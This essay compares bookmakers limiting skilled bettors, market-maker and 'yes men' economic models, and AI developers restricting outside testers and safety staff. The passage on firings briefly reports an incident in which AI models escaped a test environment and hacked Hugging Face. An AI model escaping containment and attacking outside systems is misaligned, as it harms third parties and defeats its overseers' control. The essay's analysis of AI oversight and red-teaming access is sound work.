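# Institutions that shut out their best-informed critics, and what AI developers risk repeating

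## What is an informed critic, and how do institutions shut one out?

An informed critic is a person whose bets, trades, tests or reports carry accurate information about an institution's errors, when the institution lacks that information or has not acted on it. Bookmakers find such critics among their customers, listed companies among their investors, employers among their staff, and software makers among the hackers who probe their products. AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, find them among outside testers and employees. Accurate information about an error often harms the institution that made it, and institutions of all these kinds have at times practiced exclusion, which means taking steps to stop or limit a critic's participation.

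In January 2022 Beau Wagner bet $1,000 with the bookmaker DraftKings that Evan Fournier would be the leading scorer in a basketball game between the Celtics and the Knicks, and won $50,000. DraftKings congratulated Wagner in a tweet. About a week later, according to Defector's *The Government Is Letting Sports Books Screw You*, the largest bet DraftKings would accept from Wagner on its app was $3.63.

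The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran into a different obstacle in 2026 with OpenAI's model GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had dealt with a problem in the model's safeguards and that, in its own tests, the final version blocked every serious method of misuse for hacking that it had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly run the tests needed to check this. If those tests had shown that the repair had failed, there would have been a reason to delay the launch. Such findings do delay products. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described how OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns.

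DraftKings limited Wagner on purpose. It is much less clear that anyone at OpenAI wanted the institute's check to fail, and Transformer called it laudable that the company allows outside testing before release at all. But in both cases the people who might have found an error had little opportunity to look for it.

### Accuracy and hostility

The definition has to leave out motive. DraftKings once offered bets on whether the basketball player Nikola Jokic would score more or fewer than 9.5 points, though he had averaged 25.7 the season before. ABC7's *A 13-minute error and the erosion of the bettor-bookie relationship* recounts how Matt McAfee, a bettor who often finds such mistakes, noticed this one. DraftKings had already slashed his betting limits after an earlier episode. A customer who bets on "more than 9.5" has no wish to help DraftKings but is still right about its odds. The researchers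 who held up GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, worked for the company whose product they delayed.

A critic can also harm an institution and be wrong. An investor who bets on a fall in a company's share price and publishes a false accusation may, for a while, do as much damage as if the accusation were true. Even Wagner is a doubtful case. A bet at 50 to 1 wins about one time in fifty without any skill, so a single win is poor evidence that DraftKings had misjudged anything. DraftKings did not comment, and it may have had other reasons to think he was skilled.

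DraftKings has been more explicit since June 2026, when Massachusetts began requiring bookmakers to explain betting limits to the customers they restrict. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* quotes one notice in which the company gave as its reason activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", meaning that the customer was betting where the odds looked wrong. Such a customer nearly fits the definition of an informed critic, but might have been wrong about the odds.

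### Forms of exclusion

Exclusion takes six main forms. Some are easy for an outsider to recognise, and others barely leave a trace.

The plainest way to shut out a critic is to refuse them access. In most US states, a casino can turn away a blackjack player for counting cards, which means tracking the cards already dealt to work out when the odds favour the player. Counting is legal, and the casino doesn't have to claim otherwise to exclude the player. An AI developer can similarly refuse to hand over a model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly set to withhold new models from the UK institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

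A limit lets the critic stay but caps what the critic can do. FanDuel's house rules, included in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Packet* (2024), let the bookmaker reduce a single user's stakes "in its sole discretion". WTHR reported that Cody Sudmeier won more than $50,000 from several bookmakers in six weeks and then found that one of them, Fanatics, would take no more than $15.60 on a bet. Bookmakers have a reason to limit customers. In an annual filing quoted in Legal Sports Report's *10-K Notes*, one operator told investors that individual customers could badly harm its business, and it described a very small group of professional syndicates, algorithmic bettors and people who exploit errors on its site.

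AI testers also work under limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also mentions "crushingly low rate limits", which cap how many queries a tester may send in a given period. Some of these limits are surely due to ordinary strain on busy systems, and a low cap does not prove that anyone wanted to keep the tester out.

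Contracts can restrict what a critic may say. In a non-disparagement agreement, a person promises not to criticise a company. OpenAI has committed to eliminating restrictive clauses of this kind, according to BTW Media. A contract with a tester can have a similar effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits that were called "external" although the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and in some cases could veto the publication of negative results.

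Legal threats can deter researchers who never receive one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that people studying social media platforms have faced cease-and-desist letters and account suspensions, and that AI researchers fear the same. The paper suggests that some researchers choose less contentious problems as a result, for example by testing a model's text rather than its more provocative images. This evidence comes from informal discussions among colleagues, so it cannot show how common this is, and studies that were never started are very hard to count.

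Outsiders can see that an institution has fired a critic, but they may not be able to tell why. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them had worked on its investigation of an incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports both the researchers' accusation and the company's flat denial.

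Selective listening is the least visible way to shut out a critic. The critic speaks freely, but the institution acts only on the findings that are cheap to fix. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 179 findings of significant risk in AI models by outside evaluators. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response tied to the finding. That count would include any flaws that developers fixed without saying so, and it doesn't establish whether companies passed over the expensive findings in particular.

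### Exit and voice

The economist Albert O. Hirschman supplied much of this subject's vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who notice that a firm, an organisation or a state is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to repair it by complaining or proposing a change, which he called voice. Managers who see only exit have to guess why people left. Voice is more irritating, but it comes with an explanation. Exclusion turns voice into exit by forcing out a person who was willing to stay and complain. The institution then loses the explanation, or the person gives it somewhere less convenient for the institution, as when the three people whom OpenAI dismissed published a four-page letter soon afterwards. Bettors fit the scheme less neatly, since they never set out to complain and their only voice is the bet itself. They also cannot always take their bets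 elsewhere. Defector points out that in states with tighter restrictions on gambling, customers whom one bookmaker limits are often stuck.

### How to tell afterwards who was right

When an institution excludes a critic, it can nearly always call the critic wrong, lucky or malicious. Later evidence sometimes shows whether that was true, and in betting it does so within days. Bettors are usually judged against the final odds before the event, which reflect most of what there is to know by then. Skaynews' *Sportsbooks use limits to restrict sharp bettors* gives the example of a customer who backs the Washington Commanders, an American football team, early in the week as seven-point underdogs. The bet wins if the team wins the game or loses by fewer than seven. By Sunday the Commanders are only five-point underdogs, so the customer got better terms than the final market offered, even if the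 team goes on to lose by ten. Bookmakers know this. Rob Pizzola, a professional bettor, describes customers who were thousands of dollars down and still had their betting limits cut because they kept getting better terms than the final odds.

Other fields have slower versions of the same check. If an investor says a company has inflated its profits and the company later restates them downwards, the dispute is mostly settled. A software flaw counts as confirmed once someone else can reproduce it or the maker releases a fix. A warning about danger may be confirmed when the accident happens.

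Accidents are a poor test of whether a critic is right because they are rare. Suppose a tester thinks a product has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in any given year, while its maker puts the chance at 0.1%. If the tester is exactly right, there is still about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without an accident (0.98 to the tenth power). If the maker is right, the chance is 99%. Ten years without an accident therefore favour the maker's estimate by a factor of only about 1.2, whereas an accident in any one year would favour the tester's by a factor of twenty. Few managers are likely to treat ten quiet years as such weak evidence. And if the maker heeds the warning and repairs the product, the accident is prevented, so it can't show that the tester was right.

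Reproducing the flaw avoids most of this, since nobody has to wait for the harm. But it requires a second person to have access to the product, and the UK institute could not complete this step for GPT-5.5.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where a red team is a group with permission to attack an organisation's systems as a real adversary would. AI researchers use "red-teaming" more broadly to mean deliberately testing a model for harmful or unintended behaviour, for example by searching for prompts that get round its refusals.

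An invited tester does this by agreement with the developer, often before release. Examples include the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, the latter two of which specialise in evaluating AI models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the purpose of such work is to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards, and to protect against blind spots. The developer largely decides how much an invited tester can see. Often the tester can only send prompts and read the answers, as any paying user can, which is called black-box access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.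 Apollo is working to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

An independent researcher has no agreement with the developer, so the company doesn't set the scope of the research or approve the results, but it hasn't promised to allow the research either. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2024 the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or any chance to appeal. The same terms deter people who want to misuse the models. A researcher who asks a model how to make a weapon types much the same words as a criminal would, and the company has to decide which of them it is dealing with.

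A safe harbor is meant to ease that problem through a promise or a law that protects good-faith research under stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues want both a legal safe harbor, under which the company does not sue the researcher, and a technical one, under which it does not suspend the researcher's account. In return, the researcher avoids harming others and follows set rules for reporting flaws. These rules commonly require coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher first tells the maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

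Employees usually learn of a problem through their jobs rather than by testing from outside, and those who report it are called whistleblowers. The term covers any current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to managers, authorities or the public. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit.

### Exclusion and ordinary confidentiality

A developer can keep some secrets without shutting critics out. It has good reasons to guard its designs, its customers' data and any details that would help an attacker. An outsider with deep access could leak them, although *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rates this as unlikely. Testers also need to keep some things secret, such as their test questions, because a developer that learns them in advance can train a model to pass the test.

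A confidentiality rule shuts out a critic when it stops a finding from reaching people who could act on it, rather than only protecting particular information. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. Each company could approve which pieces of its non-public evidence went into the public report, but none had editorial control over the report. Those terms kept information confidential, whereas a veto over negative results would let a developer suppress the finding itself. The distinction is not always clear, since a company that withholds a key piece of evidence can weaken a conclusion it has no power to edit.

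OpenAI's dismissal of three safety team members is a borderline case. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that the company orally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Jasmine Wang, another of the three, says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting work and which she had asked its IT staff to remove. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, and until it does, outsiders have little basis for deciding whether it enforced an ordinary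 rule or used one to get rid of a critic.

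## Why can it pay to turn away the people who know most?

An institution that shuts out an informed critic may be acting in its own interest. Economists worked out the reasons most precisely for securities dealers, who announce in advance the prices at which they will buy and sell an asset. Some customers trade because they need cash or have savings to invest, and others because they know something the dealer doesn't. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes Jack Treynor, who argued in 1971, under the pen name Walter Bagehot, that a dealer survives only if it gains more from customers who need to trade than it loses to the well-informed. Those losses come from adverse selection, in which the people keenest to trade at a given price tend to be the ones who know it is wrong.

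### A dealer with better-informed customers

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) presents the standard model of the dealer's problem. In a simple version, there is one asset, which is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. A fraction m of customers know which. The rest don't, and they are equally likely to buy or sell at any price. Customers arrive one at a time, and each trades one unit. The dealer knows m but can't tell which customers are informed, and competition from other dealers keeps the dealer's average profit at zero.

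The dealer has to set its asking price before it knows who will accept it. If the asset is worth 100, every informed customer would buy and so would half of the others, so the chance that the next customer buys is m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2. If the asset is worth 0, no informed customer would buy, and the chance is only (1 − m)/2. The two values were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a purchase raises the chance that the asset is worth 100 to (1 + m)/2. The asset is then worth 50(1 + m) on average, and this has to be the asking price, because a dealer who asked less would lose money and a rival would undercut one who asked more. The same reasoning gives a buying price, or bid, of 50(1 − m). The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is 100m.

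With m = 0.2, the dealer asks 60 and bids 40. Of every 100 customers, 20 are informed, and each of them takes 40 from the dealer, either by paying 60 for something worth 100 or by getting 40 for something worth nothing. The other 80 each lose 10 on average, because they pay 60 or accept 40 for something worth 50 as far as they can tell. The dealer loses 800 to the informed customers and makes 800 from everyone else. Real spreads also cover a dealer's running costs and profit, as Glosten and Milgrom acknowledge, but the part that offsets losses to informed customers would exist even if dealers had no costs.

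If the dealer could recognise the 20 informed customers and refuse to serve them, it would keep the whole 800 as long as it left its prices alone. If its rivals also turned informed customers away, competition would shrink the spread to nothing, and ordinary customers would each save 10. Exclusion can therefore benefit the dealer and, at least at first sight, most of its customers. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer cannot do this because its customers are anonymous, but a bookmaker can because it knows the name and betting history behind every account.

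However, the dealer also gives up information. Each purchase is evidence that the asset is worth 100, so the dealer multiplies the odds of that value by (1 + m)/(1 − m). Each sale divides the odds by the same number, which is 1.5 when m = 0.2. The dealer's prices after a run of purchases are as follows.

| Purchases so far | Estimated chance that the asset is worth 100 | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
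| 0 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 60% | 50 | 69 |
| 2 | 69% | 60 | 77 |
| 3 | 77% | 69 | 84 |

When m = 0, the multiplier is 1, so the spread vanishes and a thousand purchases in a row would leave the estimate at 50%. The dealer learns only because some of its customers know more than it does, and it loses money to those customers. It can't get the information without the losses, because it learns from the trades that lose it money.

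Turning away only some of the informed customers narrows the spread but makes the dealer learn much more slowly. If the asset is worth 100, purchases outnumber sales by an average of m per trade. With m = 0.2, the dealer needs three more purchases than sales to reach an estimate of 77%, which takes about 15 trades. If it turned away nine in every ten informed customers, m would fall to about 0.024 and the spread to about 2.4. The dealer would then need 25 more purchases than sales, which would take about 1,000 trades.

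Glosten and Milgrom make a similar comparison between markets where the informed share of traders is 0.1 and 0.2. Halving the share roughly halves the spread at any given estimate, but learning takes four times as long. If there is enough trading for the price to become nearly right in both cases, customers as a group pay about twice as much, because they face half the spread for four times as long. A partial ban on informed traders can therefore cost ordinary customers more than no ban, even though each customer gets a better price on the day.

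A complete ban avoids that problem but creates another. A dealer that has shut out every informed customer can go on quoting 50 for an asset worth 100, because nobody is left who can exploit the mistake. It loses nothing on average, since its remaining customers buy and sell in equal numbers. But the customers who sell at 50 lose, and so may anyone outside the market who relies on the price, such as a company deciding whether to expand.

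Glosten and Milgrom's model also supplies a serious argument for keeping informed traders out, because too many of them can shut down the trading through which others learn what they know. They relax the assumption that ordinary customers trade at any price and let them give up as prices get worse. The dealer then has fewer people from whom to recover its losses, so it widens the spread, and more customers leave. In one numerical example, a 30% share of insiders leaves no asking price at which the dealer can break even, so customers can no longer buy. If trading stops completely, insiders can't reveal what they know by trading, and the market stays closed until they leave or their information gets out some other way.

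Glosten and Milgrom point out that when a trade fails to happen, later traders also lose the information it would have given them, and neither the dealer nor the customer takes this into account. They suggest that everyone might gain if a dealer could lose money on some trades and make it back on others, for instance if it had some monopoly power but had to keep its spread within a limit. Such a dealer could accept early losses to get information that would be useful later, which a dealer that must break even on every trade cannot do.

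### Information as something people are paid to find

So far the informed traders have already known what the asset is worth, but in practice someone has to find out. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) asked who would bother if prices were always right. In their model, traders can pay a cost c to learn part of what determines an asset's return. Those who don't pay can still look at the price, which moves with the demand of those who do. The price is an imperfect guide because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so an uninformed trader can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage.

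Without this noise, the price would reveal everything the informed traders had paid to learn, and each of them would do better to stop paying and read the price for free. But if they all stopped, the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by starting again, unless the research was very expensive. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that when information is costly, prices have to stay somewhat wrong, because informed traders recover the cost of their research by trading on the remaining error.

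How wrong they stay depends on the cost. When some traders but not all buy the information, Grossman and Stiglitz's equations imply that the squared correlation between the price and that information, which runs from 0 to 1, equals

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of the part of the return that they can learn about, divided by the variance of the part that they can't. To take illustrative numbers, if n = 1 and ac = 0.1, the result is 0.78. If the cost doubles, it falls to 0.51. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula at all. More noise makes the price a worse guide, which makes research more profitable, so more people do it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

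Grossman and Stiglitz do not consider limits on how much an informed trader may trade, but such limits would reduce the incentive to do research. A customer with a 5% advantage who may stake only $3.63, the most that DraftKings would take from Beau Wagner after his win, can expect to make 18 cents, which won't pay for much research. An institution that limits its informed critics therefore loses the information they already have and also discourages people from finding out anything new. The second loss is harder to notice because it consists of work that nobody did.

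This does not show that society always gains when people are rewarded for information, a question Grossman and Stiglitz explicitly leave open. A trader who learns a company's results an hour before everyone else may make a lot of money and help almost nobody.

### When keeping informed traders out improves prices

When informed traders leave one market for another, prices in the second can become more accurate. Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, showed how with a model of dark pools, which are systems for trading shares without displaying orders publicly. The kind Zhu modelled matches buyers with sellers at the midpoint between the bid and the ask on a public exchange. Traders who find a match avoid paying the spread, but an order may go unfilled because no dealer is there to take the other side.

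Informed traders are less likely than others to find a match in a dark pool. If they know that a share is worth more than its price, they all want to buy, and the pool has too few sellers. Ordinary traders' orders are split more evenly between buying and selling. Informed traders therefore tend to use the exchange, while many ordinary traders leave it for the dark pool. Zhu described the pool to MIT News, in *How dark pools can help public stock markets*, as "like a screening device that siphons off uninformed traders."

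The simple dealer model shows why this helps. Suppose there are again 20 informed customers and 80 others, and 40 of the others leave for a dark pool. The informed share on the exchange rises from a fifth to a third, and each purchase now doubles the odds that the asset is worth 100. After three purchases, the dealer puts the probability of that value at 89% instead of 77%. The dealer learns faster, but the spread rises from 20 to about 33, so customers who stay on the exchange pay more to trade. Zhu's model has the same trade-off between accuracy and cost. In one numerical example with highly uncertain values, adding a dark pool cuts the typical error in the exchange's closing price from 7.1% to 2.6% of the amount at stake.

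The result depends on several conditions. When the asset's value is not very uncertain, all the informed traders stay on the exchange and the dark pool makes the price more accurate, even though fewer people then pay to become informed. When the value is more uncertain, some informed traders also enter the pool, and the improvement depends on how much delay costs ordinary traders. If ordinary traders can't move between the exchange and the pool, a dark pool can draw informed traders off the exchange and make its price less accurate. The benefit shrinks when private information stays private for longer. On the rare occasions when ordinary traders happen to trade heavily in the wrong direction, the dark pool makes the error larger. Zhu does not claim that dark pools leave society better off. Most of the studies he reviews link more dark trading to wider spreads on exchanges, as his model predicts,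 but some find the opposite.

Informed traders choose to avoid Zhu's dark pool because their orders may not go through. Some real pools restrict who may join, and that appears to work. Brattle's *Informed Trading in Dark Venues* summarises research in which the economist Nguyet Nguyen found informed trading in an open-access dark venue but not in venues that restricted access. Zhu also cites evidence that large investors get better results in a pool that shuts out short-term traders. There is a respectable case for exclusion because it protects customers who know less, and the price need not become less accurate as long as informed traders can still trade on the exchange.

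That case depends on a second market that accepts the excluded people, deals in the same thing and publishes its prices. Dark pools have one, since they copy their prices from an exchange. A bookmaker might do something similar by copying the odds of a rival that still takes large bets from skilled customers, though it would take evidence to show how well this works. A hidden flaw in a product has no obvious second market. If a developer refuses a tester access to an unreleased AI model, the tester cannot examine the same model somewhere else.

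### Employees who are judged against the boss's opinion

Bettors and traders profit directly from an institution's error, whether or not the institution likes it. Employees depend on a manager for their reward, and the manager often has no independent way to check their work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this can be enough to make employees tell managers what the managers already think, even if nobody is vain or cowardly. The problem arises because the firm needs to make its staff work hard.

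Suppose a manager must decide whether a product is safe, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. The manager's hunch is right 70% of the time. An analyst who studies the question carefully will be right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. The manager can't tell whether the analyst has done the study, so the firm pays a bonus when the analyst's report agrees with the manager's hunch. If the analyst doesn't know the hunch, the bonus rewards effort, because an honest report after a careful study agrees with the hunch 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and a guess agrees only 50% of the time.

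But suppose the analyst has heard the manager talk about the product in a meeting. Repeating the manager's view now earns the bonus every time and requires no study. The manager receives a report that is right 70% of the time, when an honest one would have been right 80% of the time, and may take the agreement as confirmation. The manager also loses every report in which the analyst would have disagreed. Those would have made up 38% of cases, and the analyst would have been right in 63% of them.

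According to Prendergast, a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. He also expects firms with this problem to centralise their decisions more. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, add that firms often fall back on bureaucratic rules for pay and promotion partly because checking up on supervisors directly tends to produce yes men. A rigid pay scale leaves an employee with less to gain from agreeing, though it may look wasteful.

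Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms don't have to choose between full effort and a truthful report. They show that a suitably designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get both. If they are right, the yes-man problem comes from poor contracts and is not an unavoidable result of having a boss. But their result is theoretical and doesn't show how many employers could write such a contract.

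Managers can also have good reasons to discount what they hear. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) studies an adviser whom a decision-maker pays to research how much to invest in a project. The payment that makes the research worth doing also gives the adviser a reason to misreport the findings. When the project is expensive, the adviser wants to exaggerate them, so the decision-maker does better by promising in advance to ignore extreme recommendations. When it is cheap, the adviser wants to play them down, so the decision-maker does better by promising to ignore mild ones. To outsiders, ignoring extreme advice could easily look like selective listening, and some of the advisers ignored will have been telling the truth.

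Staff may also go along with a mistaken view when no bonus is at stake. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled people who prefer to feel hopeful about the future and can partly choose how they interpret bad news. Denial spreads through a group when each person's denial harms the others. If my colleagues make a problem worse by ignoring it, the truth becomes more painful for me to face, so I have more reason to ignore it too. When one person's denial helps the others, denial tends to die out.

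### Who pays for the error

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that competition solves the problem. Block argued that firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real danger lies in government, which has no such check. The objection is fair for errors that hurt the firm that makes them, but much weaker when most of the harm falls on other people, because the firm can then profit from its silence until an accident happens.

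For example, suppose an engineer discovers a flaw that would cost the firm $20 million to repair. The flaw has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The firm would bear a fifth of that harm, through damages and lost business, and outsiders would bear the rest. The repair prevents an expected loss of $50 million to society as a whole, including the firm. But the firm's own share of that is only $10 million, half the cost of the repair, so it prefers to do nothing. It would repair the flaw only if it bore more than 40% of the harm. For real companies, including AI developers, the share of the harm they would bear is the figure most open to argument.

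These figures explain why the firm would ignore the engineer, and the law can give it a reason to want the engineer to be quiet as well. Courts commonly treat a company more harshly if it knew about a danger and did nothing. Suppose the firm would have to bear 60% of the harm, instead of 20%, if it ignored a written warning. Its expected loss from inaction would rise to $30 million, so it would make the repair for $20 million. Society would be better off, but without the warning the firm would have faced an expected loss of only $10 million, so it would pay up to $10 million to avoid being told. Harsher penalties for ignoring warnings make firms act on the ones they receive, but also give them a reason to discourage people from delivering warnings.

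The firm's reluctance may still be justified if most warnings are wrong. If only one in four is correct, making the repair after every warning costs $20 million each time and prevents an average of $12.5 million in harm, so even a firm that cared equally about everyone would refuse to do it. If a $1 million test could tell true warnings from false ones, that firm would test each warning and repair only the real flaws, for an average net benefit to society of $6.5 million per warning. The firm that bears a fifth of the harm has no use for the test, because it would not make the repair even if the test confirmed the flaw.

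## What do bookmakers do with customers who beat them, and what does it cost?

Bookmakers can turn away their better-informed customers, which the dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model could not do. Regulators in Massachusetts and Britain have recently collected data on how often bookmakers do this. An academic comparison of European bookmakers gives some idea of how much accuracy they lose as a result.

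### Odds, margins and skill

Suppose two evenly matched tennis players are about to play each other. Decimal odds are the amount a winning $1 bet pays back, including the stake, so fair odds on each player would be 2.00. A bookmaker might offer 1.91 on both. On average, a $1 bet then returns 95.5 cents, and the bookmaker keeps the other 4.5 cents as its margin.

Now suppose one player hurts a wrist in practice and a customer hears of it before the bookmaker does. The opponent's chance of winning is now 55%, so a dollar bet on the opponent at 1.91 returns about $1.05 on average. The bookmaker loses an average of 5 cents on that bet instead of gaining the 4.5 it had planned. As the news spreads, the bookmaker cuts the opponent's odds, which reach 1.74 by the start of the match. The customer's odds were about 10% better than these final odds, a difference called the bet's closing line value.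 Someone who waited and bet a dollar at 1.74 would lose about 4 cents on average.

Bookmakers look at closing line value because it separates skilled customers from unskilled ones much sooner than wins and losses do. After 100 bets as good as this one, about three in ten skilled customers would still be behind, and about three in ten customers with no skill would be ahead after 100 bets at 1.91 on evenly matched players. A customer can have good closing line value and still lose money, though. Someone who regularly gets odds 3% better than the final ones loses about 1.6 cents per dollar bet, because the bookmaker's margin is larger than the advantage.

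When a bookmaker decides that a customer is too good, it usually lowers the customer's stake factor, the fraction of the normal maximum bet that it will accept. Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks* quotes an official's example of a customer who tries to bet $1,000 but is allowed to bet only $20. If $1,000 is the normal maximum, the stake factor is 0.02.

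### Whom bookmakers limit

According to Ifrah Law's *Massachusetts Gaming Commission Signals Intent to Regulate Sports Wagering Limits*, all but one of the bookmakers withdrew from the state regulator's first roundtable on betting limits 72 hours beforehand. They worried about disclosing confidential practices in public and objected to the presence of known professional bettors.

In December 2024 the regulator promised them confidentiality and asked instead for the stake factor and closing line value of every customer whose limit was above or below the default. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the final odds were more likely to have a lowered limit, and customers who did not were more likely to have a raised one. On average, bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts. Of those, 70.3% could bet less than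 a quarter of the default maximum, and 12.7% could bet less than a hundredth of it. Customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs, to whom bookmakers assign personal hosts. The published memo does not report how strong the link between skill and limits was, and it notes that other factors probably affect a stake factor too.

When the regulator asked about the same accounts six months later, most stake factors had not changed, even where the customer's closing line value had changed substantially. Bookmakers may have a reason to leave limits alone, since customers who can bet only a few dollars may bet differently, or hardly at all, and their results are a poor guide to how they would do at full stakes. But this leaves a customer whom the bookmaker misjudged with no obvious way to prove it.

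Rhodes (2025), chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, reported in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* that some of the largest online bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of their 14.9 million active accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons. They had lowered the maximum stake on 2.68% of all accounts and closed 2.23%, often lowering the limit before closing the account. About 59% of the customers with lowered limits could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

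The two regulators' percentages are not directly comparable. The British figure includes closures and covers only active accounts, whereas the Massachusetts request covered everyone who had ever registered, and many of those accounts are probably dormant. Both regulators also count accounts rather than people, and keen bettors tend to have several accounts. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* contrasts the British figure with the newspaper's own survey, in which about 32% of respondents had faced restrictions in the past year. Both figures could be right. If each account had a 4.31% chance of being restricted or closed, independently of the others, a bettor with nine accounts would have a 33% chance of this happening to at least one. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey are also more likely than most customers to be good at betting or to have a grievance.

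### Why half of the restricted customers are losing

In the British data, 46.78% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, against 25.42% of all accounts. Those percentages imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones. Winners were more likely to be restricted, but bookmakers left most of them alone. Many of those customers had probably been lucky on a few small bets, and the bookmaker can expect to win its money back if they keep playing.

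The 51.29% of restricted accounts that were losing money are harder to explain. Some must belong to skilled customers in a bad run, as in the tennis example. Some customers bet on opposite results with different bookmakers, so a loss on one account may be offset by a larger win on another. Others may have been restricted for something other than forecasting, such as how they used promotions. Some restrictions are surely mistakes, made because an ordinary customer happened to bet like a professional. Rhodes's data cannot show how many accounts fall under each explanation.

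A bookmaker that made many such mistakes could still be acting sensibly. Suppose an ordinary customer bets $10,000 a year, which earns the bookmaker $450 at a 4.5% margin. A professional would bet $100,000 and win $5,000. The bookmaker then gains by restricting anyone who has more than about an 8% chance of being a professional. At that threshold, eleven of every twelve people it restricted would be ordinary losing customers. The real figures will differ, but as long as one professional costs much more than one ordinary customer brings in, bookmakers have reason to restrict people on weak evidence.

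### An experiment that bookmakers ended

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner found out how thin that evidence can be when they tried to make money from football betting without knowing anything about football (*Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, 2017). They found that the average of the odds offered by up to 32 bookmakers predicted results extremely well, once they subtracted a few percentage points for the bookmakers' margins. They could therefore use the average to estimate the true odds and look for any bookmaker whose odds were too far from it.

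If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, for example, the implied chance is 50%. Kaunitz and colleagues subtracted five percentage points, leaving 45%, for which the fair odds are 2.22. If any bookmaker offered more than 2.22, they bet on the home team. They first tested the rule on the final odds for 479,440 matches played between 2005 and 2015. It selected 56,435 bets and returned 3.5%, while random bets at the best odds available lost 3.3%. On six months of later matches, with odds recorded one to five hours before kick-off, the return was 9.9%. They then practised without money for three more months, with someone checking that each bet was really on offer, and the return was 5.5% on 407 bets.

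Then they bet real money. Over five months they placed 265 bets of $50 and made $957.50, which they report as a return of 8.5%, although it comes to 7.2%. Either figure is weak evidence of an advantage, because the standard error for that many bets at such odds is about seven percentage points. Even when they included the practice bets, a random strategy would have done as well about one time in eleven (p = 0.089). The main evidence that the method works comes from the simulations.

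Within months, some bookmakers were refusing bets from Kaunitz and colleagues or holding them for manual inspection. Others limited bets to less than $50, and Sportingbet limited one to $1.25. The researchers stopped betting, partly because they could no longer choose which matches to bet on, and concluded that the market was "rigged" against successful customers.

The bookmakers probably recognised the researchers' pattern of betting only where the odds were out of line, since 265 bets spread over many companies were too few for any bookmaker to rule out luck. This also limits how much the bookmakers lost by excluding them. From each bet, a bookmaker could learn only that its price differed from everyone else's, which it could have seen on its rivals' websites. A customer who had heard about the tennis player's wrist would have given it new information. Both customers cost the bookmaker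 money, and it may restrict both, but only by restricting the second does it give up information it could not easily get elsewhere.

### Bookmakers that accept winners

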